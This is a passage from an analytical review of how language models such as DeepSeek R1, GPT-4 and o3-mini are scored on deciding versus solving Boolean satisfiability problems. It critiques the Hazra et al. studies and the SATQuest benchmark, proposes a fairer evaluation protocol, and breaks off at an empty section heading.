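A simpler statistic, the sum of the recalls on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas minus 1, corrects for both skew and yes-bias. Suppose a model solves a share k of each kind of formula and answers "yes" to a share q of the rest. Its recall is k + (1 − k)q on satisfiable formulas and k + (1 − k)(1 − q) on unsatisfiable ones. These add up to 1 + k, so subtracting 1 gives k, regardless of q and the mix of formulas. For example, if the model answers "yes" to every formula it has not solved, recalls of 100 and 40 percent give k = 40 percent.

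This correction works only if the model solves the same share of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Suppose it finds assignments for 60 percent of satisfiable formulas, recognises only 10 percent of unsatisfiable ones and says "yes" to everything else. Its recall is then 100 percent on satisfiable formulas and 10 percent on unsatisfiable ones, so its corrected decision score is 10 percent, while its search score is 60 percent. No correction can recover the 60 percent from the model's verdicts, because it says "yes" to every satisfiable formula whether or not it has solved it. For a model with a strong yes-bias, a corrected decision score mostly measures how well it recognises unsatisfiable formulas.

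### Pair scores

A matched pair consists of two nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not. The pair score is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both formulas correctly. Zhang and colleagues call this score the Accurate Differentiation Rate and recommend it as a complement to accuracy and other conventional statistics. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, because it is wrong about one formula in every pair. Random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

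The pair score is at most the smaller of the two recalls and at least their sum minus 1, which is the guess-corrected score described above. With recalls of 100 and 60 percent, both limits are 60 percent, so the pair score is 60 percent, while accuracy is 80 percent. With recalls of 70 and 70 percent, the pair score can be anything from 40 to 70 percent, and it is 49 percent if success on one member of the pair is independent of success on the other.

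The pair score from guessing also depends on how the model guesses. A model that says "yes" at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 25 percent. A model that judges by surface features such as length scores close to 0, because the two members of a pair look almost alike and usually get the same answer. A pair score of 20 percent may therefore reflect some ability in one model and none in another.

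Pair scores are also hard to compare with search scores. Zhao and colleagues give credit for a yes/no task only if the model is right about both members of a pair, which discourages guessing, but they ask for a solution only to the satisfiable member. The decision form therefore requires two correct answers, while the search form requires only one. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of formulas, independently within each pair, and gives no answer to the rest. It scores 64 percent on the decision form and 80 percent on the search form, so searching looks easier by 16 points. If it instead guesses yes or no at random on the formulas it has not solved, its pair score rises to 81 percent and the difference almost disappears. Pair scoring can therefore hide, reverse or preserve a gap between the two forms, depending on what the model does when it has no solution.

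Matching also changes which satisfiable formulas are in the test. If an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula is made satisfiable by editing one clause, any assignment that satisfies the new formula must violate the old version of that clause, or it would have satisfied the original. Violating a three-literal clause fixes the values of three variables, so at most one eighth of all assignments can be solutions. Many low-density random formulas have a larger fraction of solutions, so a random guess is more likely to succeed on them. Search scores from matched pairs are therefore not directly comparable with scores from ordinary random formulas.

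### Length, limits, refusals and tools

A solution is longer than a yes/no answer, so a model has more chances to make clerical errors. Zhao and colleagues ask for one binary digit in the decision form and one digit per variable in the search form. A model with a 1 percent chance of dropping each digit would write a complete answer 85 percent of the time with 16 variables and 47 percent with 75. They acknowledge that long strings may be difficult for smaller models, and they report separately how often each model kept to the required format. Without these figures, readers could mistake a copying error for a failure to find a solution.

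Limits on the length of replies can have a similar effect. In the 2025 study by Hazra and colleagues, GPT-4o could write up to 16,000 tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8,192, while DeepSeek R1 had 8,000 for its answer and up to 32,000 for its chain of thought. These differences complicate comparisons between models. Measuring the decision-search gap mainly requires giving each model the same limit in both forms. Even then, a tight limit may lower scores more in the search form, because a model that runs short of tokens can still guess "yes" but can't guess a solution.

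Scoring also needs a rule for unfinished replies. When Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-5 on formulas with 50 variables, only about 20 percent of the runs finished. If an experimenter drops the unfinished runs, the score covers only the formulas the model could finish, which are probably the easier ones. Counting the unfinished runs as wrong gives a lower limit on what the model could do with more time. Sourav and Balwani separate replies that were cut off or went in circles from complete wrong answers, and put replies they cannot parse in another category.

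Refusals are another kind of missing answer. Hazra and colleagues found that models other than R1 often described a method without carrying it out, or suggested using a solver. Scoring such replies as "no" marks them correct on every unsatisfiable formula. Discarding them may remove more hard formulas from the search results than from the decision results, since a yes/no question is easier to answer without doing the work.

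When a language model has access to tools, the comparison no longer measures its unaided reasoning. In a 2024 study, Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the food-ordering puzzles into formulas and pass them to the solver MiniSat. Accuracy reached about 100 percent at every density, but GPT-4 only had to translate, because MiniSat decided whether a solution existed and found it. A model that can run code could also write a small solver, so a test of unaided reasoning has to turn off code execution in both the yes/no and solution-finding forms. Zhao and colleagues exclude tools, as do Wei and colleagues.

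### A protocol for a fair comparison

No single score avoids all of these problems, but an experiment with the following steps would avoid most of them.

1. **Formulas.** Generate at least 500 matched pairs for each combination of size and density. Label every formula with a solver and count its satisfying assignments. Choose sizes at which the model neither solves everything nor fails on everything.

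2. **Prompts.** Give the model both members of every pair in both forms, with each of the four requests in a new conversation. Use the same notation and instructions throughout, and change only the sentence that says what to return. Turn off tools.

3. **Limits.** Set the same token and time limits for both forms, high enough for nearly all replies to finish. Run each prompt several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

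4. **Checking.** Test every assignment with a program. Record valid assignments, invalid assignments, statements that no solution exists, refusals, unreadable replies and unfinished replies as separate outcomes. Count the last three as failures in the main results, and show how the scores change without them.

5. **Scores.** For the decision form, report the recall on each kind of formula, their sum minus 1, and the pair score. For the search form, report the share of satisfiable formulas with a valid assignment. Correct this share for lucky guesses with (s − r)/(1 − r), where s is the share and r is the average satisfiability ratio of those formulas. Also report a search pair score, which requires a valid assignment for one member and a "no" for the other, so that both forms demand two successes.

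6. **Uncertainty.** Give a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap itself. One method is the paired bootstrap, which Sourav and Balwani use for their own comparisons. The experimenter draws pairs at random from the results, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the values form the interval. All replies about a pair must stay together, because they are not independent.

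Correcting for guesses widens the margin of error, so the number of pairs matters. With 500 pairs and recalls of 70 percent, the margin is about 3 points either way for raw accuracy and about 6 for the corrected score. With 70 pairs, the number Zhang and colleagues use at each size, the margin on the corrected score would be about 15 points, enough to hide a moderate gap.

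## Random 3-SAT asked both ways, from GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

Two studies of random 3-SAT by the same four researchers reached nearly opposite conclusions about language models. In 2024, Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and five other models and concluded that language models cannot truly reason. In 2025, they tested DeepSeek R1 and four conventional models, found that R1 did far better than the rest, and called its progress a "step-change". Both studies distinguish the decision form (whether a solution exists) from the search form (finding one), and both found signs of a gap between the two. But both studies give far less detail on the decision form and leave unclear how the researchers obtained the yes/no answers.

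### The formulas and the prompts

Both studies generate formulas the same way, with three to ten variables and densities from about 1 to 11. For each number of variables, there are 300 formulas at each density. Density rises mostly in small steps up to 6 (0.1 for formulas with ten variables) and in whole-number steps above that. The resulting 60,000 formulas average 7.2 variables and 33 clauses. MiniSAT labelled each one, and a second program, D4, counted its satisfying assignments. About two thirds of the formulas are satisfiable because most of the densities are below 6.

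The models received a random sample of about 6,000 formulas in 2024 and about 5,000 in 2025. That is at most about 30 formulas for each combination of size and density, and a score of 50 percent on 30 formulas has a margin of error of about 18 points. The 2024 graphs average over four neighbouring densities, which reduces the noise but mixes formulas of different sizes. For example, density 4.1 occurs only with ten variables, while density 4 occurs at every size.

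Each formula came either as a food-ordering puzzle or as a list of integers. Both prompts told the model to think step by step and show its work. The puzzle prompt asked for a list of dishes to order and a list of dishes to leave out, and the integer prompt asked for a dictionary of variables and values. Some runs also included three solved examples in the prompt.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
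| Main model | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeek R1 |
| Other models | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8×7B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Formulas tested | about 6,000 | about 5,000 |
| Token limit | 4,096 for GPT models and Mixtral, 2,048 for Llama 2 | 8,000 to 16,000, plus up to 32,000 for R1's chain of thought |

### GPT-4 and five other models in 2024

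On the search form with integer lists, GPT-4 Turbo did fairly well at low and high densities, but its accuracy fell to about 10 percent in the hard region, where conventional solvers also take longest to run.

The curves extend to densities where every formula is unsatisfiable, so a correct "no" must count as a success. At the density where half the formulas are unsatisfiable, a model that always returned an empty dictionary would therefore score 50 percent. If GPT-4 scored only 10 percent there, it was right about at most a fifth of the unsatisfiable formulas. On the rest, it must have given an assignment that didn't work or no usable answer.

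GPT-4's accuracy on the decision form also dipped in the hard region. Hazra and colleagues describe the search form as "slightly" harder for GPT-4 than the decision form, but they do not report the size of the gap. Their description is difficult to reconcile with the 10 percent figure, because tossing a coin would score 50 percent on the decision form at any density. Either the gap in the hard region was large, or GPT-4's yes/no answers there were far worse than chance, which is possible if refusals and unreadable replies counted as wrong.

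The other five models also solved the decision form "more readily" than the search form. But all the models except GPT-4 struggled to recognise unsatisfiable formulas, so they were biased towards answering yes. The researchers show this in confusion matrices, which are tables of how often a model gave each verdict on satisfiable and on unsatisfiable formulas.

A bias toward "yes" would explain much of their advantage on the decision form. Always answering "yes" would score 66.5 percent on the full set, but accuracy would fall from close to 100 percent at low densities to zero at high ones, with no recovery. This fits the study's finding that only GPT-4 showed the easy-hard-easy pattern. The evidence is inexact because the confusion matrices come from the food puzzles and the accuracy curves from the integer lists. Still, the results give little reason to think these five models could tell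 whether a solution existed when they couldn't find one.

### Translating the puzzle for a solver

In the solver-assisted condition, GPT-4 Turbo only translated the food-ordering puzzles into formulas, and MiniSAT solved them. Accuracy was close to 100 percent at every density, including those in the hard region.

This rules out misreading as the explanation for GPT-4's failures. If GPT-4 had misread the puzzles, its translations would have been wrong too, and MiniSAT would have solved the wrong formulas. GPT-4 evidently understood what each guest wanted but failed to find an order that suited them all. The integer lists support this conclusion, since they need no interpretation and GPT-4 did about as badly on them.

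The other models translated less reliably and often broke the required format, so the solver couldn't read their output. Hazra and colleagues also point out that the puzzles follow a fixed template, which a simple program could translate without a language model. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well GPT-4 would translate a problem described in ordinary, ambiguous language.

The gap between decision and search disappears when the solver is attached. Hazra and colleagues recommend in both studies that the language model translate the problem and the solver do the search.

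### DeepSeek R1 against four conventional models

The 2025 results on the search form for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 resembled earlier results. Their accuracy was high in the easy regions and fell to about 10 percent in the hard region, where solved examples in the prompt did not help. R1 also did worse in the hard region, but its accuracy there was higher than the other models' accuracy on easy formulas.

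The comparison with V3 is the most informative because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Hazra and colleagues suggest that R1's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for reaching a goal rather than for imitating the style of worked solutions. R1 also had a much larger token budget, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the conventional models mostly finished their replies before reaching their token limits. Their replies stayed about the same length however long the formula was, whereas R1's grew with it.

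Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, also outperformed the conventional models in an April 2025 preprint of the study by Hazra and colleagues. The preprint also includes smaller Qwen models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Their accuracy on the search form generally rose with size.

The researchers also tested the models on two kinds of formula that conventional algorithms solve quickly, 2-SAT and a form of Horn-SAT. Each clause in the Horn-SAT formulas has one or three literals, at most one of them unnegated, so unit propagation alone can settle every formula. R1 was nearly perfect on both kinds. The conventional models' performance dipped on 2-SAT around a density of 1, where random 2-SAT formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, and showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT.

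Unlike the 3-SAT set, these two sets consist mostly of unsatisfiable formulas. Only 4,860 of the 29,600 2-SAT formulas and 5,036 of the 31,200 Horn formulas are satisfiable, so always answering "no" would score about 84 percent on each. R1's nearly perfect score is too high to come from that strategy, but a score in the eighties from a conventional model would be very weak evidence that it can solve these problems.

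On the yes/no question, R1 was the only one of the five models that did not struggle with unsatisfiable formulas. It also recognised satisfiable formulas accurately, but in the hard region it often failed to find a satisfying assignment for them. This is the 2025 study's main evidence of a gap between R1's performance on decision and on search.

### Accuracy and the number of solutions

Both studies also examine how accuracy on the search form depends on the satisfiability ratio, leaving out unsatisfiable formulas and treating the easy and hard regions separately. In 2024, GPT-4's accuracy rose with the ratio in both regions. The other conventional models in both studies showed the same tendency.

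Part of this rise is automatic, because a model that writes down random values succeeds with probability equal to the satisfiability ratio. On the formulas with the most solutions, random assignments would succeed about 40 percent of the time in the hard region and 62 percent in the easy regions. The important measure is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the ratio, but the studies do not report that difference.

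Even an accuracy well above the ratio would have more than one explanation. A model that searches properly but stops early would also do better when solutions are plentiful, because it would be more likely to find one before stopping. So the upward slope doesn't show whether a conventional model is guessing, relying on surface features of the formula or searching briefly.

R1's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the ratio. This is stronger evidence of reasoning than its high average, because a model that depended on lucky guesses would do worse as solutions became rarer. Hazra and colleagues compare R1 with a conventional solver on this point. The comparison is limited because a solver is always right, while R1 made mistakes at every ratio and did worse in the hard region. If scarce solutions did not cause that drop, another likely cause is length, since formulas in the hard region have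 more clauses to keep track of than those at low ratios.

A backtracking solver needs less time above the threshold than near it. In the April preprint, however, R1's replies grew longer as density increased and stayed long in the upper easy region. When one line of search showed that a formula had no solution, R1 often tried other strategies before accepting the result. A solver does not need to do this, because exhausting the search proves that no solution exists.

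### What R1 wrote as it searched

The researchers read R1's chains of thought and matched their steps to known algorithms. In one example, R1 and GPT-4o both wrongly declared a formula with ten variables and 30 clauses unsatisfiable. Of the 1,024 possible assignments, 16 satisfy it, including a simple one in which only x₇ is true.

GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and gave each new variable whichever value satisfied the current clause. It set x₁₀, x₇ and x₃ to true and x₄, x₆, x₅ and x₉ to false. These values violate the eighteenth clause, (¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄). A backtracking solver would have gone back and changed a value, but GPT-4o concluded that the formula had no solution. Changing its first choice, x₁₀, to false and setting the three remaining variables to false would have satisfied every clause.

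R1 came much closer to a real search. It first looked for clauses with a single literal and for variables that occur with only one sign, which are safe to set immediately. It then counted how often each variable occurred, chose values, worked out their consequences and backtracked when it reached a conflict. Sometimes it jumped back past several choices to the one that caused the conflict, as modern solvers do.

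At one point, R1 had set x₁₀ to false, x₇ to true and x₉ to false. Six of the 16 solutions have these values. R1 tried x₅ true, which leads to a conflict, and correctly went back to try x₅ false. But with x₄ also false, it decided that the eighteenth clause required x₅ to be true, overlooking that x₁₀ being false already satisfied the clause. All six solutions have both x₄ and x₅ false, so this mistake ruled them all out. R1 later tried x₁₀ true, where only one solution remains. It then wrote that every path it tried led to a contradiction and that the formula might therefore be unsatisfiable, although it had left parts of the search tree unexplored.

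This example shows R1's two main weaknesses, a tendency to stop early and poor bookkeeping. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 sometimes overlooked a clause, for instance by checking only 47 of 48, or treated a variable as still set after backtracking past the point where it had set it.

R1 can also accept a solution to a puzzle that has none. In one such puzzle, with seven dishes and 35 guests, it produced an order and checked it guest by guest. It counted two guests, Tara and Kavi, as satisfied because naan was not on the order, but both like naan, and nothing else in the order satisfied them. R1's reasoning was generally less organised on the puzzles than on the integer lists. It struggled to turn the guests' preferences into something like a formula, which would have let it use the methods it applied to integers.

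The traces support the claim that R1 searches, because they contain intermediate assignments, conflicts and corrections that fit the particular formula. However, the researchers published only a few annotated traces, all of them failures, and don't report how many of R1's wrong answers came from stopping early and how many from a slip. Those numbers would help explain the decision-search gap, because the two errors affect the scores differently. When R1 stops early and says "no" to a satisfiable formula, it is wrong on both forms. When it overlooks a clause and gives an assignment that violates it, it is wrong on the search form but may still get credit for a "yes" on the decision form.

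### Where the yes/no answers came from

Both studies define the decision form as a task in which the model answers "yes" or "no", but neither includes a prompt for such an answer. The model is told to return two lists of dishes in the puzzle prompt, a dictionary in the integer prompt, and a translation in the only other task prompt. The studies may have used a separate yes/no prompt without printing it, or they may have taken the verdicts from the replies to the search form, counting an empty answer as "no" and anything else as "yes".

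Several details point to the second possibility, though they are not conclusive. Under the definition of the search form, too, the model should answer "no" if there is no solution, but the printed prompts call for empty lists or an empty dictionary, so the definitions do not quote the prompts literally. In one version of the 2024 study, a caption places accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas in the decision problem under the search version of the food puzzle. When Hazra and colleagues discuss the formula that R1 and GPT-4o got wrong, they treat a reply to an integer-list problem as a prediction that the formula is unsatisfiable.

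The answer affects what the confusion matrices mean. If the models answered a separate yes/no question, the matrices show their judgments about whether a solution exists. If the verdicts came from search replies, the matrices only show how often each model returned a non-empty answer. A model that always filled in the lists, whether or not they were correct, would then appear to recognise every satisfiable formula and no unsatisfiable one. The researchers found roughly this weakness in all the models except GPT-4 and R1.

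It also changes what R1's gap means. If the yes/no question was asked separately, R1 correctly said that a solution existed in cases where it couldn't find one when asked. If the verdicts were instead taken from its search replies, the gap means only that R1 returned assignments that didn't work, and search scores could not have been higher than yes/no scores.

The 2025 study does not clearly report decision results by density. Hazra and colleagues write that performance on the decision form follows a similar trend to the search form, and they refer to a chart in the appendix, but according to its caption, that chart compares prompts with and without solved examples. Both the April preprint and the later conference version have this mismatch. In both, the only charts captioned as decision results are the confusion matrices, which combine all densities and so can't show whether the gap is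 larger near the threshold.

### "Sound" and "complete"

Hazra and colleagues describe R1 as more "sound" than "complete" in the caption to the confusion matrices in their April preprint. They use "sound" to mean that it correctly detects whether a formula is satisfiable, and "complete" to mean that it is guaranteed to find a solution. So they are claiming that R1 does better on the decision form than on the search form.

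In logic and computer science, "sound" and "complete" usually mean something else. A solver is sound if every answer it gives is correct, so any assignment it reports satisfies the formula and any formula it reports as unsatisfiable is unsatisfiable. It is complete if it always reaches an answer. Local search programs are a standard example of sound but incomplete solvers. They start with a random assignment and keep changing the values of variables to satisfy more clauses. Any assignment they report satisfies the formula, but they may never find one, and they can't prove that none exists.

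By the usual definitions, a sound solver never answers "yes" to an unsatisfiable formula. Recognising most satisfiable formulas is not evidence of soundness, because a program that always answered "yes" would recognise all of them. R1's better performance on unsatisfiable formulas is more relevant, since it means R1 gave fewer false "yes" answers than the other models.

An invalid assignment, however, is a failure of soundness. If R1 returns an order that leaves two guests unsatisfied, it has falsely presented that order as a solution. Hazra and colleagues count an invalid assignment from R1 as incompleteness, just as they do when it returns no assignment.

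Stopping early is closer to incompleteness in the usual sense, but a sound solver that ran out of time would return "unknown". The prompts allowed R1 to return only an assignment or an empty answer, and an empty answer meant that no solution existed. Whenever R1 stopped early on a satisfiable formula and returned an empty answer, it therefore made a false claim. A prompt that allowed "not determined" as a third answer would separate the searches R1 reported as unfinished from those in which it claimed to have proved that no solution existed.

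In their conclusion, Hazra and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" in a more standard way, writing that R1 is neither perfectly sound, because it reaches incorrect conclusions, nor complete. This agrees better with the traces than the contrast in the caption does.

### From "incapable" to "step-change"

Hazra and colleagues use the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou's definition of reasoning as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge" to answer a new question. In 2024 they observed that solvers are fast in the easy regions because simple rules of thumb work there, and that no such rules are known to work near the threshold. They inferred that GPT-4 succeeded on easy formulas by exploiting statistical features and failed on hard ones because it could not reason. One such feature is prompt length, which grew from about 500 tokens at low densities to about 1,200 at high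 ones, where the answer is nearly always "no".

The results don't establish this conclusion, because a limited ability to reason would produce the same curve. Formulas near the threshold take more steps to solve, so MiniSAT would also succeed less often there if it were stopped after a small number of steps, even though it would be using the same valid method on every formula. The dip shows that GPT-4 could not carry out enough correct steps, but not whether it could carry out any.

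Hazra and colleagues also extended their 2024 conclusion beyond the models tested, from GPT-4 to current transformer-based language models in general, and they kept the phrase "incapable of performing true reasoning" in a version for a 2025 workshop. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2025), Pan, Ganesh and colleagues proved that a transformer of the same general type can decide 3-SAT by writing out a backtracking search in its chain of thought, and they built and tested such a model. The proof allows a different network for each size of formula and uses weights that the researchers designed, so it does not show what GPT-4 had learned. But because it shows that the architecture is not the obstacle, poor results from six models could not establish that language models as a class were incapable.

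The 2024 study also predicted that making models larger was unlikely to improve performance radically in the hard region. R1's results do not clearly refute this, because its advantage over V3 came from further training and longer chains of thought, not from a larger network.

The "step-change" claim has better support. R1 outperformed its own base model by a wide margin, its accuracy did not depend on how many solutions a formula had, and its chains of thought contain recognisable search. Hazra and colleagues suspect that all the models' training data included satisfiability problems, since the models readily use the names of standard algorithms. But the researchers generated the test formulas themselves and had not released them, so R1 could not have memorised the answers.

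The two sets of measurements are consistent, since conventional models did badly in both years and the favourable conclusion in 2025 applies to a new kind of model. But the standard of proof changed without much explanation. In 2024, failure in the hard region counted as evidence that a model could not reason at all. R1 also did worse there in 2025, but Hazra and colleagues described its reasoning as incomplete. The second reading is more reasonable, but it would also allow for some reasoning in GPT-4.

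The small size of the formulas limits both conclusions. An average formula has about seven variables, and so about 128 possible assignments. Within 32,000 tokens, R1 could use about 250 tokens on each assignment, which might be enough to check them all. With ten variables, it would have only about 31 tokens per assignment, too few to write out most of the checks, so a full search would have to rule out many assignments at once. Separate results for each formula size would show how much of R1's accuracy depended on formulas it could have solved by trying every assignment.

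## SATQuest: separate yes/no and solution tasks on paired formulas

The 3-SAT studies left unclear whether the models ever received a plain yes/no question. Zhao and colleagues print separate prompts for the yes/no question and for finding a solution, and their SATQuest benchmark tests nine models on both. On satisfiable formulas, the models correctly said that a solution existed more often than they found one in 35 of 36 combinations of model and question format. But the benchmark's main score for yes/no questions, the pair score, also depends on unsatisfiable formulas. In 21 of the 36 combinations, the models scored higher on finding solutions than on the pair score.

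### The formulas and the two prompts

The test set has 140 matched pairs of formulas, ten for each size from 3 to 16 variables, with four clauses per variable. To make a pair, a program draws random sets of clauses until a solver finds an unsatisfiable one. The program then flips the signs of literals until the formula becomes satisfiable. The two formulas therefore have the same number of literals and almost the same structure.

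These are not 3-SAT formulas, because their clauses vary in length. A density of 4 therefore does not place them just below the 3-SAT threshold of 4.27. The first satisfiable formula in the set, which Zhao and colleagues print on their code page, has three variables and 12 clauses, some of them repeated. Without the repeats, it is:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

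The only one of the eight assignments that satisfies the formula sets x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false. The correct answer is "1" in the decision form and "110" in the search form.

The decision prompt tells the model to determine whether the formula is satisfiable, and the search prompt tells it to "find a satisfying assignment". Both ask for step-by-step work. Models receive the search prompt only for satisfiable formulas, and it gives them no way to answer that no solution exists. Its wording implies that there is one, which gives models a reason to keep looking, whereas in the studies by Hazra and colleagues a model could stop early and return an empty answer. This makes the search task somewhat easier than usual, and it means that SATQuest does not test how models respond when asked for a solution to an unsatisfiable formula.

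All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier. Five are reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The other four are conventional models. The published results come from a single run of each model, so a score of 50 percent on 140 formulas has a margin of error of about 8 points.

SATQuest also has three harder tasks, in which the model must find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible (maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT), a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, or a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be true together. o3-mini scored highest on all three, with 71, 54 and 19 percent respectively. Averaged over all five tasks, o3-mini scored 56 percent and R1 42 percent. The paper's text reports an average of 38 percent for GPT-4.1, but the paper's detailed results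 average 26 percent, which matches its chart.

### Results in logical notation

The first table gives the results, in percent, for formulas written with ∧, ∨ and ¬.

| Model | Satisfiable formulas classified correctly | Unsatisfiable formulas classified correctly | Pair score | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95 | 66 | 63 | 86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89 | 87 | 78 | 76 |
| QwQ-32B | 94 | 81 | 76 | 85 |
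| R1-trained Qwen 32B | 76 | 90 | 70 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 32 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87 | 34 | 26 | 32 |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 61 | 24 | 21 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 11 | 10 | 18 |

On satisfiable formulas alone, the gap between the yes/no task and the solution task is 9 to 13 points for o3-mini, R1 and QwQ-32B. It is 45 points for GPT-4.1, 55 for V3 and about 75 for the two Qwen2.5 models.

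The largest gaps are the weakest evidence of skill at deciding. Qwen2.5 32B called 91 percent of the satisfiable formulas satisfiable, but also about 89 percent of the unsatisfiable ones, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from a bias toward answering yes. GPT-4.1 distinguished the two kinds to some extent, calling 99 percent of satisfiable formulas satisfiable and about 68 percent of unsatisfiable ones. This 31-point difference is still smaller than the 54 percent of formulas for which it found a solution.

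R1's gap is harder to explain by a general bias toward answering "yes", because R1 wrongly called only about 13 percent of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. However, it may have answered "yes" more readily when a search had made progress without finishing. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether R1 did this or could recognise that a solution existed.

The R1-trained Qwen 32B is the one exception to the pattern on satisfiable formulas. It found solutions for 83 percent of them but classified only 76 percent as satisfiable. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the wording of the search prompt probably helped, because a model told that a solution exists is less likely to stop searching.

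### Four ways of writing the same formula

SATQuest presents each formula in four formats: logical notation, DIMACS, a story and a negated story. DIMACS, the format that SAT solvers read, lists the clauses as rows of integers. In the story, a chef bakes cookies for friends, and each variable represents whether one kind of cookie is crunchy or chewy. The clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) becomes a friend who wants crunchy chocolate, chewy maple or crunchy ginger cookies. In the negated story, the same friend is unhappy only if the chocolate is chewy, the maple crunchy and the ginger chewy. This condition is logically the same, but the reader has to negate it to recover the clause.

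The next table covers the other three formats. Each cell gives four percentages, in the first table's column order: satisfiable formulas classified correctly, unsatisfiable formulas classified correctly, pair score and solutions found.

| Model | Machine format | Story | Negated story |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100 / 59 / 59 / 87 | 99 / 79 / 79 / 90 | 99 / 68 / 68 / 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74 / 94 / 71 / 67 | 88 / 49 / 41 / 57 | 75 / 75 / 58 / 61 |
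| QwQ-32B | 86 / 76 / 65 / 75 | 84 / 53 / 46 / 39 | 81 / 74 / 60 / 50 |
| R1-trained Qwen 32B | 69 / 87 / 64 / 62 | 79 / 42 / 30 / 50 | 66 / 64 / 41 / 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 / 39 / 34 / 52 | 79 / 25 / 19 / 36 | 66 / 52 / 39 / 36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88 / 23 / 16 / 27 | 76 / 29 / 21 / 34 | 68 / 51 / 40 / 34 |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 74 / 18 / 14 / 24 | 32 / 29 / 8 / 3 | 41 / 8 / 4 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89 / 13 / 12 / 6 | 81 / 19 / 15 / 8 | 17 / 76 / 14 / 4 |
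| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 / 10 / 8 / 8 | 54 / 42 / 23 / 6 | 15 / 90 / 11 / 2 |

On average, the nine models found 53 percent of solutions in logical notation, 45 percent in the machine format and about 35 percent in each story format. Zhao and colleagues write that all the models do best in logical notation, but on the search form seven did. o3-mini did best on the plain story, and V3 did slightly better on both stories than in logical notation. By pair score, only four models did best in logical notation.

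The machine format contains the same information as logical notation and has no story to interpret, yet on the search form R1 scored 9 points lower with it, QwQ-32B 10 points lower and the R1-trained Qwen 32B 21 points lower. Zhao and colleagues looked for the reason in the chains of thought. In one, R1 had set x₆ to false and was reading the clause "-2 -9 6", which then requires x₂ or x₉ to be false. R1 concluded that both had to be false, as if the clause meant "and" instead of "or". The scores of GPT-4.1 and V3 fell less on this format, and Zhao and colleagues observed that these models sometimes rewrote the clauses in logical notation before starting. The researchers give no counts for either behaviour, so this explanation rests on a few examples.

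The models also answered "no" more often in the negated story, although the formulas were the same. Average accuracy on satisfiable formulas fell from 87 percent in logical notation to 59 percent, while accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas rose from 48 to 62 percent. The two Qwen2.5 models nearly reversed their answers. In logical notation, the 7B model was right on 93 percent of satisfiable and 11 percent of unsatisfiable formulas. In the negated story, the figures were 15 and 90 percent. The mentions of dislikes and unhappy friends may have pushed the model towards "no".

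On satisfiable formulas, the 7B model's decision-search gap shrank from 75 points to 13, while the share of solutions it found fell from 18 to 2 percent. The model had become worse at both tasks, and the gap shrank because its default answer changed.

### When the search score is higher

Zhao and colleagues write that accuracy on the search form is "often lower" than on the decision form. This describes the results on satisfiable formulas well. By their own pair score, however, the search form has the higher score in 21 of the 36 combinations, the decision form in 14, and one is a tie. The search score is higher in:

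- all four formats for o3-mini
- every format except the negated story for GPT-4.1 and V3
- every format except the machine format for the R1-trained Qwen 32B
- both story formats for R1
- logical notation and the machine format for QwQ-32B and the R1-trained Qwen 7B
- logical notation only for Qwen2.5 32B and 7B

Many of these differences are too large to be due to chance. Search leads decision by at least 10 points in 15 combinations, while decision leads by that much in only three. One of those three is Qwen2.5 7B on the plain story, where its pair score of 23 percent is close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

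Only the pair score requires two correct answers, so these results do not show that the models found searching easier than deciding. In the machine format, for example, o3-mini recognised every satisfiable formula and found solutions for 87 percent of them, but its pair score was 59 percent because it recognised only 59 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas.

A search score that also required success on both formulas in a pair would be a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues did not ask for solutions to the unsatisfiable formulas, but the yes/no answers can stand in for the missing replies. With this substitution, o3-mini's search score could be at most 66 percent in logical notation, compared with its yes/no pair score of 63. In the other three formats, the maximum equals the yes/no pair score. Its lead of 11 to 28 points on the search form therefore almost disappears when both forms require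 two successes.

Zhao and colleagues plot accuracy on the search form against the number of choices a conventional solver makes, and accuracy generally falls as that number rises. They give no such curve for the decision form, so how the gap changes with difficulty remains unknown.

### Malformed answers and invented checks

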